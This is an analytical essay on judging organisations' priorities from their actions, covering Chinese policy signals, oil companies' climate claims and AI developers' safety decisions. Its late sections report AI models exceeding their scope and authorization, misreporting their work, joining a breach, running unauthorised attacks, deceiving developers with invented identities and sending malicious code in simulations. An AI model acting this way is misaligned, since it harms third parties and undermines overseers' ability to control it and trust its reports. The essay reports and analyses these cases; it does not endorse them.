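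Zhong (2024), in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China’s Next Moves*, gives an example from after the index's publication. During the 2019 trade talks, the index suggested that China would not make substantial concessions, and the talks broke down two weeks later. This is only weak evidence for the index, because Zhong helped to create it and chose the example, and a forecast of no change is usually right.

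In January 2020 China signed an agreement to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. The economist Chad Bown later calculated that it had bought none of that extra amount. The forecast might therefore be judged wrong if a signed promise counts as a concession, but right if only actual purchases count.

In a fairer test, people who had not seen the index would first list China's major policy changes since 2019. The list might include the 2021 restrictions on private tutoring and the sudden end of strict COVID-19 controls in December 2022. The testers would then count how many of these changes followed a jump in the index, and how many jumps were followed by no major change.

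Chan and Zhong (2021), in *Predicting Authoritarian Crackdowns*, tried to forecast whether and when China would crack down on protesters in Hong Kong. They looked for a pattern like the one in the *People's Daily*'s coverage of the 1989 protests, which ended with the army's attack around Tiananmen Square. One crackdown isn't enough to show which features are common to crackdowns and which were specific to 1989. The outcome is also hard to score, because Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020 instead of sending in the army.

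### What four oil companies said, planned and spent

In *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, Mei Li, Gregory Trencher and Jusen Asuka (2022) compared the four companies' words, strategies and investments from 2009 to 2020. They counted terms related to climate and clean energy in the companies' annual reports, separated pledges from concrete actions in their strategies, and examined investment measures such as spending and oil and gas production.

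Mentions of "climate", "low-carbon" and "transition" increased, particularly at BP and Shell. The companies' strategies also moved towards clean energy, but contained more pledges than actions. Spending on clean energy was small and poorly disclosed, and all four companies still depended financially on fossil fuels. Li and colleagues concluded that none of them was changing its business model, and that accusations of greenwashing were well founded.

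BP objected that a study of 2009–2020 could not fully reflect the strategy the company had adopted in 2020. Shell pointed to its target of net-zero emissions by 2050 and its shareholders' support for its plans. ExxonMobil said it intended to play a leading part in the energy transition while staying flexible about investments, and Chevron described plans to expand lower-carbon businesses alongside its existing ones. BP's reply was the strongest because researchers could check it against later events.

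The table combines estimates of low-carbon investment by CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies, with the companies' later announcements.

| | Low-carbon share of investment, 2010–18 | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| BP | 2.3% | In February 2025, cut planned transition spending by more than $5 billion a year |
| Shell | 1.3% | In September 2025, abandoned a partly built biofuels plant in Rotterdam |
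| Chevron | 0.2% | Cut its lower-carbon budget from $1.5 billion for 2025 to $1 billion for 2026 |
| ExxonMobil | 0.2% | In December 2025, cut its low-carbon plans up to 2030 from as much as $30 billion to about $20 billion |

The companies' annual reports were a better guide to their relative positions than Li and colleagues' conclusion might suggest. BP and Shell discussed climate more than the two American companies did, and gave low-carbon energy a share of investment about six to ten times as large. But an analyst who concluded from the reports that BP was becoming a clean-energy company would have overlooked almost 98% of its investment.

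BP changed its conduct after 2020. It promised to cut oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It also reported that the share of its investment going to "transition growth engines" rose from 3% in 2019 to about 30% in 2022, though that category included its convenience shops, so the share going to clean energy was smaller. But BP lost more than $1 billion on planned American offshore wind farms in 2023. A company interested only in its image could have improved it for less.

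BP then weakened the production target to 25% in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025. Its new plan raised oil and gas investment to about $10 billion a year and left $1.5 to $2 billion for the transition. The retreat fits Li and colleagues' view that fossil fuels remained the core of the business. However, oil and gas had also become more profitable after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and higher interest rates had made wind farms more expensive. Under those conditions, a company might have moved money back to oil without changing its priorities.

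Ørsted, a Danish energy company that sold its oil and gas production business in 2017, is a rough comparison for BP. It faced the same interest rates and many of the same problems with wind farms, but in February 2025 it cut its investment plans up to 2030 by about 25%, while BP cut its planned transition spending by roughly three-quarters. This suggests that problems with renewable energy don't fully explain BP's decision. BP still had a profitable oil business to invest in, and it gave the higher returns there more weight than its earlier promises.

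So the retreat is better evidence for the study's reading of BP's priorities than for the charge that BP was insincere. BP's managers may have believed in 2020 that clean energy would become profitable enough for the company to serve both aims, but they chose oil once they thought the company had to choose.

### Who relies on the statement

A promise of retaliation from Goebbels was informative because he needed Germans to keep believing him and could expect them to notice within months if nothing happened. Managers who make a pledge for 2050 face little of that risk, because they will probably have retired by then. BP's target for 2030 was more informative because outsiders could compare it with the company's production and investment each year.

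A company may face little penalty for breaking even a specific promise if the people who could punish it don't want the promise kept. BP's climate promise did little to constrain it because many of its shareholders wanted it to back down. Elliott Management, an investment firm that had bought about 5% of BP, was pressing it to improve returns. About 24% of votes at the annual meeting in April 2025 went against re-electing the chairman, Helge Lund, partly in protest at the retreat on climate, but he had already announced plans to leave.

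American securities law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, but executives who knowingly publish a false figure for last year's spending can face prosecution. An analyst therefore has more reason to trust the spending figure than a plan in the same report.

Companies direct their staff mostly through budgets and internal targets that outsiders never see. Executive pay is an exception, because listed companies in Britain and the United States have to explain publicly how they reward their top managers. If a chairman says that oil production should fall while the bonus formula rewards managers for raising it, the formula is the better guide to what the managers will do.

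## Publications and release decisions at AI developers

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a 2026 blog post, estimates how much of the research published by three AI developers is about safety. The sample was 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A Google language model estimated from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Items with a safety probability above one half counted as safety research.

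Over time, Anthropic's safety share fell clearly, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. This surprised the blogger, because people who work on AI safety usually rank Anthropic above the other two. The blogger concluded that Anthropic's reputation came mostly from the period around 2023, and that anyone judging by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

These trends come from small samples. OpenAI averaged about six posts a year and Anthropic about 17. If, in the long run, half of a company's posts are about safety, chance alone would typically move a single year's share by about 20 percentage points with six posts and 12 points with 17. The counting rule also ignores uncertainty about individual titles. Ten titles that each have a 45% chance of being about safety count as zero safety posts, when the best guess would be four or five.

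Readers soon found a bigger problem, which was that the blogger's program had not searched the separate alignment site where Anthropic puts many safety posts that aren't on its main blog. One reader used Claude to list 15 examples, including *Subliminal Learning* and an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Most of the 15 date from late 2024 or 2025, so leaving them out affects the trend in the safety share as well as its level. If Anthropic's main blog had 30 posts in 2025 and 10 were about safety, the share would be 33%. Adding 15 safety posts from the other site would raise it to 25 out of 45, or 56%, which might be enough to remove the decline.

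The blogger accepted this criticism, released the language model's classifications so that others could check them, and planned a second version. In June 2026 the post still had its original figures.

Google DeepMind's safety share is probably too low because the company also publishes a lot of scientific research, on subjects such as proteins and weather, that has little to do with its language models. If 100 of its 233 papers were of this kind and 30 were about safety, the safety share would be 13% of all papers but 23% with the scientific papers excluded.

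### How the publication filter changes the share

The most serious problem is that all three companies withhold most of their research on making language models more capable. Better data collection would not solve this. The blogger had expected successful results to appear after about six months, but a reader replied that developers rarely share research that helps their best models. Companies have more reason to publish safety research, because it gives less away to rivals and improves their reputation.

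The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning the amount of safety research divided by the amount of other research. If s is the true safety share, and p_S and p_C are the fractions of safety research and other research that the company publishes, then

published odds = s/(1−s) × p_S/p_C.

The filter therefore multiplies the true odds by the ratio of the two publication rates. The table shows the true share that a published share of 40% would imply at different ratios.

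| Safety research is this many times as likely to come out | True safety share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 6% |

Outsiders don't know the ratio, and it can change from year to year. Suppose a company always spends 20% of its research effort on safety, and publishes half of that work and a tenth of everything else. Safety would make up 56% of its publications. If it then began to publish a fifth of everything else, that figure would drop to 38% with no change in the research. The blogger acknowledged that something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where the people behind products such as the programming tool Claude Code had become more vocal. OpenAI's rise could equally come from greater secrecy about capabilities.

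Companies can hold back safety research too. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind told the blogger that it was relatively hard to get resources or permission to publish. If they are right, a count of papers will make DeepMind look less interested in safety than a rival that does the same work and publishes it freely.

The filter seems to work in the opposite direction for the test results that Wan and colleagues counted. A high capability score advertises a model but doesn't help anyone copy it, whereas a new training method is useful to every competitor. An analyst therefore has to consider what a company would gain or lose by releasing each type of document before deciding which way the count is biased.

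### Mapping and grading safety work

A count of safety papers is more reliable when it compares one kind of safety research with another. In 2024 Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams collected papers on safe AI development that the same three companies had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the 80 papers into nine research approaches and looked for neglected ones, such as the safety of systems in which many AIs interact. If a company publishes the same share of its safety research on every subject, the mix of subjects in its papers will match the mix in its research. But it may publish a smaller share on some subjects because some safety findings are embarrassing or dangerous to reveal.

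The blogger recommended the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as a much better version of the January count, but in the index outside experts grade each company's practices, not the share of its effort that goes to safety. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A company with a small but well-run safety programme could get a better grade than one that spent more on a badly run programme.

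The July 2026 grades were based largely on public documents. The grades for current harms depend less on what a company discloses, because outsiders can test a released model themselves. Most of the other areas concern what happens inside the company. If a company does well both in the index and in a count of safety papers, the two results confirm each other less than they appear to, because a generous publication policy would improve both.

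### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Holding back a finished model can cost a company sales, which publishing a safety paper rarely does. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explained that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users what it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than the earlier GPT-6 Astra on both evaluations.

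The obvious interpretation of OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is that it gave up revenue for safety. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson thinks that the company deserves credit, but that a private company should not be making such decisions.

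Some people will always suspect a publicity stunt, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive. Jackson replies that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, and that OpenAI must have known this.

A more plausible commercial explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra was a poor product. A business that asks an AI agent to fix one program doesn't want it to change three others and then give a misleading account of what it did. A developer that cared only about profit might also have shelved the model, especially since customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

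OpenAI also had legal reasons for caution. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in ways it had not intended, though nobody has linked those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI had released a model after its own tests showed that the model was more likely to exceed its instructions, and the model had then broken into something, the test results would have been damaging evidence in court. OpenAI has also published a governance framework that explains how its safety practices fit the legal requirements of California and the European Union.

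Whether OpenAI restricts the model internally would help to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI could let its own researchers keep using GPT-6.1 Astra if it was worried about unhappy customers, since researchers can put up with the model's habits, but it would restrict internal use too if it was worried about what the model might do. Jain said that development had to be safe in both settings but that the bar was "extremely high" for models that reach users, which suggests a somewhat lower bar for internal use.

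The test scores of later models would also help explain the delay. OpenAI said it would keep building on the same base model, and according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If GPT-6.2 did much better on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed, customers waited because OpenAI enforced a standard. If it did about as badly, OpenAI either relaxed the standard or had another reason for the delay.

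An earlier pause is harder to explain as quality control. After OpenAI's models were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and suspended research in which its most capable models could run code or use the internet. Customers would never have seen most of that research, so their complaints can't have been the reason for suspending it. Fear of another breach could have been the reason, but concern for safety and concern about lawsuits would both have led to the same pause. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened, so its managers also had an embarrassing gap in monitoring to close.

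An analyst who considered only the model OpenAI shelved would overlook the risks the company accepted a few weeks earlier, when it released GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and it expanded its safety testing. It released Astra 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the critical threshold and said the company had significantly strengthened its protections. At the end of September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects, though it often seemed to suspect that it was in a simulation.

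### Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed the commitment in a new version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026.

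Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

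Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem: if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

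On this account, Anthropic replaced a promise it might not have kept with ones it can keep. It left its existing safeguards in place and promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

The commercial interpretation is that Anthropic expected the promise to hurt its business and dropped it before that happened. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in its statement. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that they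 now expected some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with the business.

Legal and financial concerns may also have motivated the change. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic now covers its legal obligations in a separate document, which keeps its more ambitious aims apart from the rules a regulator can enforce. The company was also eight months from filing to sell shares, and investors might have disliked an open-ended promise to stop developing its main product. No public evidence shows that either concern influenced the decision.

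The safety and commercial explanations both predict that Anthropic will keep developing AI if its rivals do, which is the situation that matters most. They differ on whether it wants to stay at the frontier for safety or for sales. The policy change can't show which is right, because Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it neither released nor withheld a dangerous model when it rewrote the policy.

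Anthropic's behaviour with a large lead over its rivals would be a better test of its priorities. In its new policy, Anthropic still says it will delay development if it has a highly capable model, no competitor will soon have one, and it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Nobody could overtake it quickly in that position, so the collective action argument would not apply, and a company that put sales first would want to exploit its lead. However, Anthropic decides for itself whether it is far enough ahead, and may stop delaying as soon as it no longer believes it is.

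Outsiders can already check which easy-to-keep promises Anthropic makes. Williams and Freund suggest that it could commit to minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or require its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Competition explains why a company would drop a promise that could halt its business, but not why it would refuse to require a board vote. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026, each with a marked-up comparison, so outsiders can at least see which promises it adds or drops.

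A company that wants to slow down but can't do so alone should also welcome a law that binds its rivals equally. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic had done less to obtain stronger regulation than its own argument implied it should. Its chief executive's call in September for developers to slow down together fits the argument better, but asking for a joint slowdown is a much smaller sacrifice than supporting a specific bill that would delay the company's next model.

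### How much outsiders can infer from a refusal

Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to give safety a high or a low priority. They might put the chance that most of its publications are about safety at 50% if the priority is high and 40% if it is low. Finding that most are about safety should then raise their estimate that the priority is high only from 50% to 56%. Suppose instead that the developer shelves a model that failed its safety tests, and that outsiders would have put the chance of this at 60% if the priority is high and 20% if it is low. Their estimate should then rise from 50% to 75%.

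The 20% allows for a model with faults that customers would also dislike, as GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have had. If customers wouldn't have noticed the faults, a developer that gives safety a low priority might shelve the model only 3% of the time, and the estimate should rise to 95%. A costly signal like this is informative because a developer that doesn't care about safety has little reason to send it.

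Several refusals can be weaker evidence than their number suggests. OpenAI's slower release in August, its pause in training and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra all came within a few months, during a run of security incidents and under the same public scrutiny. If the three were independent and each tripled the odds of a high priority, together they would multiply the odds by 27. Given their shared circumstances, they may be little more than one piece of evidence about how OpenAI behaves under pressure.

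Even when a developer sincerely refuses to release a model, the refusal shows only the minimum weight it gives to avoiding incidents, and a release shows only the maximum, as with the highway agency's choices of route. If a developer gives up $100 million in profit because it expects a model to cause five serious incidents, it must value avoiding each one at $20 million or more. If it expected 50 incidents, the minimum would be only $2 million. Outsiders don't know how much profit or how many incidents OpenAI's managers expected from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra, so they can't calculate either limit.

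Outsiders also see an incomplete set of decisions. A developer may abandon a risky model early without telling anyone, or approve one without publishing its poor test results. To estimate a weight as McFadden did for freeways, researchers would need a list of the models a developer considered releasing, with the expected benefits and risks of each and the decision it made. Anthropic's risk reports could supply some of this information, since the company has promised to explain in them why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. At one report every three to six months, outsiders would have 10 to 20 reports after five years.
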